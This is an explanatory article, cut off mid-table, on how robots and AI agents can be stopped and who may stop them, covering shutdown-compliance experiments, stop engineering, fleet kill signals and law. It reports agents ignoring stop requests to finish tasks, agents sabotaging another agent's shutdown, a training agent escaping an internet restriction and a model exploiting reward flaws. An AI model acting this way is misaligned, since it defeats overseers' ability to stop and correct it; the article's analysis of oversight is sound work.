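Finishing the job is also the reason Omohundro gave for resistance. In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one reader argues that the models did reason that staying on would help, but gave more weight to a clear instruction. One of the researchers replies that wanting to finish one task is much narrower than a general tendency to preserve oneself, and that the experiment is evidence only of the former. The researcher is right about the evidence, but the reader's argument shows why the motive might not stay narrow. A model can finish a maths test and then stop, but a machine told to keep a building safe, or a curious robot that aims to improve its skills, never finishes and so could always have a reason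 to stay on.

### Newer models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. Thornley is a co-author. The team inserted a request to stop partway through records of software agents at work and noted what each model did next. They ran 63,000 tests, covering every combination of the seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six kinds of request and ten points of interruption. The agents could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from their operator.

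Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent in recorded conversations with real developers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 per cent. These rates are far below those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 on the maths problems, but the two tests measure different things. Biyani and colleagues counted an agent as non-compliant if it kept working, and gave it no shutdown mechanism to interfere with. The low rates therefore don't prove that newer models have improved.

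In the developer conversations, 61 per cent of non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed the signature showing who sent the request. The agents' stated reasons often concerned the work. One model, Kimi K3, verified a request but postponed stopping because it had completed a fix and not yet submitted it. Others treated a warning that their budget was nearly used up as a reason to hurry. Stated reasons may not be the real ones, but these fit the explanation that agents resist stopping in order to finish their work.

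Cancelling the task produced the least non-compliance in all three sets, which also seems to fit. But the cancellation message said only that the team no longer wanted the work. It didn't mention terminating the agent, so an agent that wanted to survive would also have had less reason to object.

Removing the signature check made a large difference. Biyani and colleagues also hid false stop requests in the data agents were reading. The right response to these was to carry on. The table shows results for the set of tasks with the most resistance.

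| Model | Ignored a real request, with signature check | Ignored a real request, without | Obeyed a false request, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

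Some of what looks like resistance may therefore be caution about strangers. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of real requests when it couldn't check them, but it also ignored all but one of the false ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for almost anybody. A burglar could switch off a patrol robot that behaved this way by claiming to be the guard.

All these tests begin when the operator asks the agent to stop. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would score as fully compliant if it had manipulated its operator into never asking.

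## How can one robot, or a whole population, be stopped safely?

Stopping the patrol robot can be dangerous even if it obeys every order to stop. If a guard cuts the power while the robot is halfway up a staircase with a fire extinguisher in its gripper, the robot and the extinguisher may fall down the stairs. With a large group of robots, the order also has to reach every robot.

### Three kinds of stop

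The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three kinds of stop.

| Stop | What happens | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Category 0 | The power to the motors goes off at once | The machine coasts, sags or falls unless brakes hold it |
| Category 1 | The motors bring the machine to a halt, then the power goes off | Braking depends on working motors and controls |
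| Category 2 | The motors bring the machine to a halt and stay powered | A fault could set the machine moving again |

An emergency stop has to end with the power off, so only categories 0 and 1 qualify. Category 2 suits a short pause, and designers often add a monitor that cuts the power if the machine moves when it should be still.

Cutting the power at once sounds like the fastest way to stop, but often it isn't. A machine that slows down steadily travels

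distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

before it halts. If a wheeled robot is moving at 2 metres a second and its motors can take 2 metres a second off its speed every second, it stops within 1 metre. If it has no brakes and the power goes off, friction might slow it only a quarter as fast, and it would roll 4 metres.

Many robots have brakes that close automatically when the power fails, but not always on every joint. Mecademic's manual for one robot arm (2020) warns that only joints 1, 2 and 3 have brakes, so the end of the arm sinks when somebody switches it off. Switching it off would therefore put a hand underneath in more danger.

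A two-legged robot has a worse problem because its motors must constantly make small corrections to keep its weight over its feet. Without power, its knees and ankles give way. Locking the joints doesn't fully solve this, since a robot locked in mid-stride may topple over. It would be better for the robot to finish the step, crouch and then cut the power, as in a category 1 stop, but it would keep moving for a second or two first.

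Some robots need several commands to shut down. The *Additional Usage Notes* for a mobile robot with an arm instruct the user to move an unfolded arm to one set position, then to its driving position, before sending the shutdown command. This sequence is reasonable for a routine shutdown at the end of the day, but it doesn't help if the arm is about to hit somebody.

### Stopping in the middle of a task

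A bank's computer can cancel a half-finished transfer as if it had never begun. A robot that has half-poured a pan of hot oil can't do the same. As Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out, stopping partway through a physical action can create risks of its own. He recommends that engineers define approved exits in advance, so that a robot which loses its authorisation in mid-task has a safe state to go to. For a warehouse robot, the exits might be these:

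- On open floor with nothing in its arms, it stops where it is.
- In a doorway or on a ramp, it first moves to clear, level ground.
- With a crate in the air, it lowers the crate onto the nearest free surface.
- With a person holding the other end of the crate, it stands still with the power on until the person has a safe grip.

Some ways to stop a machine safely may already exist. Many industrial valves have a spring that returns them to a fail position when they lose air or power. Two industry standards, PackML and ISA-88, describe the states a production machine passes through as it stops. Gill-Lakhowal advises engineers to check which situations these valves and standards cover.

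Stopping mechanisms designed for faults and hazards may not cover a withdrawn authorisation. If a landlord ends a security firm's contract at midnight, the firm's patrol robot is no longer authorised to continue its round, but it is no more dangerous than before, so its sensors would detect no reason to stop.

During an exit, the robot also keeps acting after it has lost permission to do its task. Somebody has to approve this beforehand, and Gill-Lakhowal recommends documenting who did, how quickly the withdrawal of permission reaches the motors, and what authority the robot has throughout the action. Otherwise an approved exit looks much like disobedience. The software agent that postponed stopping also gave unfinished work as its reason, since it hadn't yet submitted a fix. A time limit would help to distinguish an approved exit from disobedience. For example, the robot might have ten seconds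 to put the crate down before its brakes lock.

Gill-Lakhowal suggests testing the exits by withdrawing authorisation at random points and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan. This could take many trials. If the plan fails only during a moment that makes up 2 per cent of the task, 50 random trials have a 36 per cent chance of missing the failure, and it takes about 150 to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Engineers who can guess when the plan is likely to fail should also test those moments deliberately.

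### Interventions that end by themselves

Often, people do not need to shut the robot down. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, proposes that designers provide for interventions that change an automated process temporarily. Unlike an emergency stop, which terminates the process, these interventions let the machine take over again at a set time or when a particular event occurs.

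His main example is a car that parks itself. Its driver could intervene in several ways:

- She halts it while a group of small children goes by, and then it carries on.
- She parks it herself, because it is about to roll onto the soil around a tree.
- She makes it change direction further from the tree, for this manoeuvre only.

In the terms used for the patrol robot, these are a pause, an override and a correction with an expiry date.

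Herrmann also includes interventions people make to learn something. Suppose software predicts from pressure changes that a factory pump is about to fail. The operator might keep a spare ready and ignore the warning to see whether the pump really fails. Or she might temporarily raise the threshold for a warning, then check whether the software would still have given the correct warnings it gave in the past.

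Interventions can be set to end automatically in case people forget to cancel them. If the guard tells the patrol robot to stay out of the lobby during a party and forgets to cancel the order, nobody patrols the lobby for weeks. Herrmann therefore wants the user to see that normal operation has resumed. But an intervention can also end too soon. If the car pauses for 30 seconds and the children take 40 to pass, it sets off among them. It would be better for the car to wait until the way is clear, but it would have to rely on its sensors, and the driver may have stepped in because a camera was dirty. After a dangerous incident, it seems safer for a person to restart the machine.

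Herrmann does not want people to intervene routinely, and he thinks they should reconfigure or replace a system that requires it. For example, a guard who has to halt the patrol robot on the same wet staircase every night should change the robot's instructions.

### A robot that anyone can stop

A bystander usually has no access to a robot's controls. The Californian start-up Satyress considered this when designing ThreeHalves, a large remote-controlled robot with a horned, human-shaped upper body on four legs. It can carry tools such as a chainsaw for forestry and disaster work. Dezeen's *Satyress designs centaur-like robot to give workers “superpowers” for dangerous jobs* reports that the company's founder, Beau Gaston, has been working on the robot since 2022.

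According to GameStar's *Der riesige Zentauren-Roboter mit der Kettensäge*, the company's website explains how to immobilise the robot. If the air pressure in its system drops, brakes engage and bolts lock. Anyone can cause this by piercing one of the connected air tanks in its chest and trunk with a bullet or a sharp object. A gentler option is the emergency stop button on its stomach. In *The Debrief*'s *It's Obviously Quite Over the Top*, Satyress said that nobody can guarantee software or controls against every fault, and that the tanks let people lock the brakes from a distance without necessarily wrecking the robot.

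Lorries have used the same principle for decades. Air pressure holds their parking brakes off, so a leak puts them on. Stopping a robot this way requires no radio link or working software. But a slow leak would also stop the robot when nothing else was wrong, and locking its joints would not by itself switch off a petrol chainsaw. *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026) also notes that being able to shoot a robot does not make shooting it legal.

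Satyress also limits where the robot can go. The robot is slow to get through a standard American door, and with larger horns it would not fit at all. No one has publicly tested any of this on a working machine. The company told *The Debrief* that it was still testing components and that any commercial version was more than two years away.

### A stop signal for 1,000 robots

Piercing air tanks is not a practical way to stop a large fleet, so an operator would normally broadcast a signal. Suppose that it reaches each of 1,000 robots with probability 0.99. On average,

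1,000 × 0.01 = 10

robots keep running. The probability that all 1,000 stop is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 0.004 per cent. For a single signal to have a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all, it could miss each robot only about once in 100,000 times.

Sending the signal again is much easier than building such a reliable link.

| Times the operator sends the signal | Average number still running | Chance that all have stopped |
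| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| 3 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

These figures assume that losses are independent, meaning that a robot that misses one signal is no more likely to miss the next, and that whether one robot misses a signal doesn't affect whether another does. Real losses often have a common cause. Ten robots in a basement with no reception will miss the third signal as well as the first. Or suppose the transmitter failed one time in a hundred and otherwise reached every robot. The average number still running after one signal would again be 10, but there would be a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all and a 1 per cent chance of stopping none.

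The robots could confirm that they have stopped, but confirmations get lost too. If one in a hundred is lost, the operator hears nothing from about 20 robots, half of which have stopped. If the robots have identifiers, the operator can send someone to look for the ones that didn't reply. In an anonymous swarm, the operator knows only how many replies are missing.

A robot can also receive the signal but not act on it, for instance because its outdated software does not recognise the command. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) describes this kind of failure with promise theory, in which one agent influences another only to the extent that what the first offers overlaps with what the second accepts. Burgess argues that the receiver always determines whether a command takes effect, and that sending it more forcefully does not settle a conflict between autonomous agents.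 Repeating the command would therefore not stop the robot with outdated software. His argument applies less to a stop that bypasses the software, such as a loss of air pressure that locks the brakes.

### Permission that lapses

An operator can avoid relying on a stop signal by giving each robot a permission that expires unless somebody renews it. Similarly, the brakes on some trains come on unless the driver keeps pressing a pedal or handle. To halt the fleet, the operator stops sending renewals. This also stops robots that signals can't reach, such as one in a basement, as long as their timers work.

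The drawback is that lost messages now halt robots that should be running. With the same loss of 1 in 100, about 10 of the 1,000 robots miss each renewal and stop. If they can resume at the next renewal, about 10 are stopped at any time. If a person has to restart each one, and renewals go out every minute, only about 547 robots are still running after an hour without restarts.

The operator can reduce needless stops by letting the robots miss a few renewals, but then a real stop takes longer. If renewals go out every ten seconds, the choice looks like this:

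| Missed renewals in a row before a robot stops | Robots halted needlessly in each period | Longest wait for a real stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | about 10 | 10 seconds |
| 2 | about 0.1 | 20 seconds |
| 3 | about 0.001 | 30 seconds |

In 30 seconds a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second covers 45 metres. That may be acceptable in a cabbage field but not on a station platform. The figures for needless stops also assume that each robot loses the signal independently. A lorry parked in front of the transmitter for a minute could halt every robot behind it, whichever row the operator has chosen.

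Whether a robot should stop when it loses its connection depends on what would happen to it once it stopped. A lawnmower can safely stop on the grass, but a driverless taxi in the middle lane of a fast road must first get out of traffic, and it must be able to do so without a connection.

### When a fleet of taxis stops

Over 100 driverless taxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan one evening in spring 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), police began receiving reports at around 9 pm and, after a preliminary investigation, attributed the stoppage to a "system malfunction", which they did not explain. The taxis belonged to Baidu, which made no immediate comment. Nobody was injured.

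One passenger read on the taxi's screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed an SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, and eventually got out alone. Others were afraid to leave because their taxis had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides.

Baidu had hundreds of taxis in the city, and separate faults would hardly ever stop more than 100 of them in one evening. The stoppages very probably shared a cause, which the independence assumption leaves out. Standing still was also a poor safe state for the cars on the ring road. It may have been the only one available if the malfunction had disabled their steering or navigation, but the police statement gave no details of the malfunction.

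A sensible response by one car can cause trouble when hundreds do the same. Jacobs observes in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo's rule for dark junctions works for an isolated broken light, but that the scale of the San Francisco power cut produced gridlock at many large junctions.

Waymo had more warning of a storm on 18 November 2026. It told reporters that it had tracked the weather and reduced its Bay Area fleet before pausing the service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere. Withdrawing cars gradually leaves fewer on the road to be stranded, but a sudden malfunction doesn't allow time for this.

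### Robots that affect one another

Stopping one robot can change what the others learn. Suppose two delivery robots use the same narrow corridor, one behind the other, and people halt the front robot on 40 per cent of trips. The robot behind earns 1 point when the front robot keeps moving and nothing when it is halted, so it averages 0.6 points per trip. If a longer route earns it 0.7, it learns to avoid the corridor even though nobody has interrupted it.

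In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) extended the idea of interruptibility from one learning machine to several. They considered two kinds of learner. One kind, the joint action learner, observes what the others do and separately estimates the value of each combination of actions. The rear robot would record 1 point for entering the corridor when the front robot moves and 0 when the front robot stands still. Interruptions change how often each combination occurs but not how many points it earns. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that joint action learners can be safely interruptible under realistic conditions.

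An independent learner considers only its own actions, so it mixes the two cases, and the same conditions are not enough. The remedy is to tell the robots when an interruption occurs and have them discard their experience from that period. The rear robot would then value the corridor at 1 point, as if nobody ever halted the robot in front.

Robots that learn only when none of them is halted could waste a lot of experience in a large population. If each of 1,000 robots is independently halted 1 per cent of the time, all of them are running together only 0.004 per cent of the time, so they would learn almost nothing. To learn more, they would have to ignore interruptions too far away to affect them, and somebody would have to decide how far that is.

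In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond show that agents which are corrigible individually, meaning that each leaves its off switch alone, can become incorrigible as a group once they respond to each other's strategies. Extending the earlier off-switch example suggests how this could happen. In that example, acting immediately was worth 2.8 points to the robot, and waiting for a perfect judge was worth 6. Suppose two robots from rival firms want the same job, and chance decides who gets it if both act at the same time.

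| | The other robot waits | The other robot acts at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This robot waits | 3 | 0 |
| This robot acts at once | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Each robot does best to wait if it is sure that the other will wait too. But unless it thinks the chance of that is more than 87.5 per cent, it does better to act at once. It would act because it expects to lose the job while its owner decides, not because it has become less willing to accept the owner's judgement.

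In a September 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, AI agents interfered directly with another agent's shutdown in 38.3 per cent of runs, against 8.4 per cent in controls, Financial Express reports. The researchers had given them no task to finish, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026). The explanation that best fitted the tests on single models therefore does not easily fit here. These controlled experiments do not show how often working robots would interfere, but they are a reason to send a stop order to each robot directly rather than have robots that run on language models pass it along.

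### The switch as a target

A central switch that can stop 1,000 robots would be useful to attackers. Someone who controlled it could demand a ransom from a taxi company or block a city's main roads during a robbery. US federal officials have warned that foreign adversaries might interfere remotely with networked robots, according to *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’*.

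What an attacker can do depends on whether the robots wait for a stop signal or need a renewed permission.

| Attack | Robots that wait for a stop signal | Robots that need a renewed permission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jamming the radio | The operator can't stop them | They all stop |
| Forging messages | The attacker can stop them all | The attacker can keep them running |

Cryptographic signatures make forgery much harder, but they do nothing against jamming or a stolen key.

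The operator can require more than one key to stop the fleet. Suppose three people hold keys and any two can stop it. If each has a 1 per cent chance of losing a key to a thief, independently of the others, thieves have about a 3 per cent chance of getting at least one key but only about a 0.03 per cent chance of getting at least two. If each person can be reached 95 per cent of the time, again independently, at least two are available in about 99.3 per cent of emergencies. But finding the second person takes time, and choosing the key holders means deciding who should have authority to stop the fleet, as well as how the system should work.

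Dividing the fleet also limits the damage a stolen key can do. With ten groups of 100 robots and a separate key for each group, a thief with one key can stop only 100 robots, though the operator has to send ten orders to stop the whole fleet in an emergency. A button on each robot's body limits an attacker even more, because someone has to walk up to every robot to press it.

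## Who has the authority to stop a machine now?

A red button lets people stop a machine, but it does not settle who has the right to press it. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, treats the ability to stop a machine and the right to do so as separate problems. Perez asks four questions about any way of stopping a machine: what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision.

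Anyone present may press an escalator's stop button, and the danger is visible, but people don't always press it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Passengers went past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, although every one of them had the ability and the authority to stop it. The man died ten days later.

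### Perez's count of incidents

Financial Express reported that about 80 per cent of the 1,213 AI incidents in Perez's study had no usable stop, and that in four out of five cases without a stop, the missing element was legal. The first claim misdescribes the study, and the second needs a large qualification.

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses involving AI, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He set aside 80 to develop his coding rules. Two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then read the reports on the other 1,400 and answered the same questions without seeing each other's answers:

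1. Was the AI central to the harm?
2. What, if anything, stopped the system?
3. If nothing did, could anything have stopped it?

Perez dropped 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental. Where the models disagreed, he decided the case himself or applied rules that he had fixed in advance. The remaining incidents divide up like this:

| Outcome | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
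| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had the legal authority | 506 | 42% |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had built the technology | 126 | 10% |

The machine was not stopped in 80 per cent of incidents, but in 340 of those somebody could have used a stop, as the passengers at the station could have. Only 52 per cent lacked a usable stop. Multiplying the two figures in the press would suggest that missing legal authority explained 64 per cent of all incidents, but Perez's own figure is 42 per cent.

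Even that figure depends on how he counted deepfakes. His rules classify harm from AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap, because the main thing missing is a duty to take the content down and a way to enforce it across borders. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those 249 counted as technical gaps, the legal share of the missing stops would fall from 80 per cent to 41 per cent. Perez tests a smaller change, reclassifying only the 78 cases that the rule settled after the models disagreed, and gets 68 per cent. He accepts that nobody can yet screen such content reliably, and that a reader who gave this more weight would call many of the cases technical.

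The models also gave the same answer to the third question only 60 per cent of the time. When Perez re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which their answers matched, he changed five. The finding that most systems kept running is more reliable, since it holds for 83 per cent of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically. But the database mostly records things that went wrong, so it would seldom include a stop that prevented an accident.

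For robots, the main result reverses. Among the incidents in which a stop was possible but absent, Perez found this:

| Type of system | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Produces an output and does no more | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Acts over several steps with little supervision | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The 30 technical gaps in the last row involve 15 vehicles, eight robots, six software agents and one other system. They don't show that the law on stopping robots is adequate. In one of Perez's examples, a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall in 2016. He counts this as a technical gap because the robot couldn't detect the hazard in time. Nobody could have ordered a halt in the second before the collision, so the question of who had the authority to stop the robot didn't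 arise.

The last row also leaves out the stops that people had but didn't use. Perez's sample contains 120 incidents with such systems. Something stopped the system in 38, no stop was available in 35, and nobody used the available stop in the other 47. His rules put many doubtful cases into that last group, so its exact size means little, but the group is still a reason not to blame technology alone.

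When a system was stopped, it was usually by an institution. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies intervened in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. An automatic cutoff inside the system stopped it in only 32.

### Operators and supervisors

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to build it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The system must then halt in a "safe state", a term the Act doesn't define. Under Article 26(5), the deployer, which is the organisation using the system, must suspend use if it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Perez points out that no public authority may use the Article 14 stop button.

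Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026 and now in force, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside certain regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Many robots are legally machinery. The new regulation removed machinery from the AI Act's full high-risk regime to avoid overlapping rules, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. The European Commission must instead add the high-risk requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. Robot makers will therefore find their version of the AI Act's Article 14 there.

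The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, includes a rule on stopping autonomous mobile machinery. According to HMS Networks, which sells industrial networking equipment, the rule is in section 3.2.4 of Annex III. Where relevant, the machinery must have a supervisory function that sends a person information about what the machine is doing. CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, a guide from the European farm machinery industry, explains that the machine must also alert this supervisor, who can stop and restart it. The supervisor can also move it to a safe position, but can't use the function to operate it for ordinary work. The machine must not run in autonomous mode while the function is off.

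The manufacturer must provide this ability, but the firm that runs the patrol robot would still choose the supervisor, and could choose someone with forty other robots to watch. Until January, the older Machinery Directive remains in force. It requires an emergency stop on most machines, but not a remote supervisor.

A certifying body can also halt sales of a type of machine, though this does not switch off machines already in people's buildings. Under the consolidated Machinery Regulation published by the European Union (2026), if the body finds that the certificate for a type of machine is no longer valid, it withdraws the certificate and the manufacturer must stop placing that type on the market.

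### Governments and running systems

Perez also surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something. Only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to systems in operation. The EU gives the power to stop them to private parties, while South Korea and Vietnam give it to the state.

In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. They must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build such a shutdown into their systems, so an agency may lawfully order the use of a shutdown that was never built into the machine.

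Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete of the national laws. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, and a state agency can also require a suspension. Waiting for a serious incident protects businesses better than it protects the people involved in the incident. The agency can act earlier on older systems that the law temporarily exempts, if it finds that they risk causing serious harm.

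The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the kind that might direct a robot as well as a chatbot, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power controls whether the model is available, but it does not give the Commission a way to stop a robot that has already received its instructions.

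The survey leaves out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as driving. Those laws contain some of the strongest powers over robots.

### Police, firefighters and driverless cars

A state that licenses driverless cars can take the licence away. California's motor vehicle department suspended Pony.ai's permit for driverless testing in 2021. Texas law, which Perez cites, requires the state to suspend, cancel, revoke or restrict a vehicle's authorisation when it isn't in safe operational condition. Both powers are in force, but a permit decision takes too long to help a firefighter when a driverless taxi is parked across the hose.

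California's Assembly Bill 1777, whose main duties took effect on 1 July 2026, lets an emergency official send a driverless car company an electronic message marking out an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area. A car with nobody at the wheel must also have a voice link that lets nearby officials talk to a remote human operator. If the car breaks a traffic law, a police officer can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, since there is no driver to ticket.

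The official therefore has the authority to stop the car but depends on the company to do it. Two minutes is quick for an organisation, but a car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers a mile in that time. The arrangement also needs a working connection, which may not be available in the kind of emergency the fire brigade attends.

Police can also have trouble telling whether a car is obeying. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco pulled away from an officer who had stopped it. Perez counts this as one of only two incidents in his sample in which a system resisted being stopped. Cruise said at the time that the car was looking for a safer place to pull over. If so, it was leaving the road in an approved way, but the officer on foot had no way of knowing that.

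### Who may bring down a drone?

In the United States, hardly anyone has the authority to stop a drone. Federal law makes it a crime to destroy or disable an aircraft, and the Federal Aviation Administration counts drones as aircraft. Jamming a drone's radio signal is also generally illegal. Someone who can identify a drone over their garden may therefore still have no right to stop it.

Congress has made exceptions for the departments of defence, energy, justice and homeland security, each for particular places and missions. The SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defence legislation of December 2025, also lets state and local police and prison authorities stop drones if their officers complete federal training. These rules, now in force, apply to credible threats to protected people, places and events, so a trained officer can't bring down a drone merely because it is a nuisance.

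The law on stopping a drone is the same whether or not it has a pilot, but the methods differ. An officer can sometimes take over the radio link between a drone and its pilot and land the drone. A drone that navigates by itself may have no such link, which leaves rougher methods, such as a net or a projectile, that can drop it on people below.

### Commanders

The main rule for American weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. The weapon must keep its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. Trained operators must also have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions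 on and off.

The directive binds the department's own staff, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. It also sets design requirements, so a commander may have complete authority over a weapon but be unable to exercise it if the weapon loses its radio link.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, in force since 1978, requires people conducting an attack to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military one. The duty falls on people, who can meet it only if someone is watching closely enough to notice the mistake. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol.

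Governments have for years discussed an agreement on autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons, whose members decide by consensus. Their expert group was due to finish its work for a review conference in November 2026. A new protocol takes effect six months after the twentieth country accepts it, so nothing agreed at that conference could bind a commander before May 2027. Such a treaty would restrict what each country does with its own weapons, but it would not give anyone the authority to switch off another country's.

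### Users

An owner needs no special law to switch off a robot at home. China's industry ministry has proposed an ethics standard for humanoids that would give users a one-click switch to end the robot's emotional mode without turning off the robot. The standard isn't binding yet.

A button that makes a companion robot behave like an appliance again could matter to someone who finds its affection unsettling, or whose father has begun to prefer it to visitors. If the robot were about to step on the cat, the user would need a different button to stop it.

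Other Chinese rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover online services that imitate human interaction. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop providing it, and keep the records. Regulators can order the service stopped if the provider refuses to make corrections. In the United States, twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots. Georgia, Connecticut and Washington forbid operators from discouraging a user who wants to take a break. None of the twelve requires the operator to end a conversation, even when the user is in distress.

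### Developers

The developers of the most capable AI models have stopped work several times in 2026, mostly on their own authority. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety policy. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but continued developing it.

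OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two further measures that month. For two weeks the company halted training aimed at deployment, and it delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a restriction on internet access. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

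In each case OpenAI decided what to stop, how much of it to stop, and what would count as safe enough to restart. Outsiders may not hear of such a pause. Anthropic reversed some of a model's training in February after finding that the model had been exploiting flaws in its reward, and froze a set of training environments in April, but disclosed neither until August.

Perez examined the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and found that none requires the company to build a way to halt a running model. OpenAI's policy commits it to halting further *development* at the Critical level. The company has since been working on how to stop running models. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI is using an AI system to monitor its agents and aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".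 Under such procedures, software would decide when to stop other software, with authority delegated by the company.

A government can also stop a model with a law meant for something else. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, but it trained a new filter to block it and restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July.

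The order was an export control. It stopped the models quickly, but no published rule had specified what evidence would justify it or what Anthropic had to do to get them back.

### Where nobody holds the authority

Someone who wants to stop a software agent, or a robot that runs on a remote language model, has several places to try. Perez lists six:

| Where to act | Who usually controls it | What may carry on |
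| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | Its developer | Instructions it has already given |
| The agent's links to tools and services | The organisation using it | The agent, by another route |
| The server running the agent's program | That organisation or a cloud company | The program, restarted elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The developer | The program, with requests already sent |
| The chips | The chip maker or a regulator | Chips somebody already has |
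| The electricity | A utility or data centre | Everything already done elsewhere |

No instrument in his survey covers the servers, chips or electricity supply that a deployment runs on. None provides for a halt at several of these places at once or sets the order in which to act. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* cites guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that an emergency control may have to cut an agent's network access and its connection to the machines running its model, as well as stop the agent's own processes. That guidance is advisory and gives no official the power to do this.

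Suppose the patrol robot's language model runs in another country. The guard can stop the robot by cutting its power, but has no authority over the model, whose developer may never have heard of the building. The guard also cannot recall the robot's message telling a locksmith to change the locks.

The rules also leave gaps for people near the robot. The tenant whose fire exit it blocks can press its emergency stop, if there is one within reach, but none of these rules lets the tenant order the security firm to move it. The Californian rule on clearing an area covers driverless cars, and the powers over drones don't extend to a machine on the pavement. A police officer who removes a delivery robot must rely on general powers over obstructions and public safety, which don't cover how to stop it safely or who may restart it.

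### Proposals for frontier AI

American politicians have proposed several ways to fill the gap for frontier AI (the most capable models). None of the bills below is law.

| Proposal | Who would hold the power | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 1047 | The developer | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
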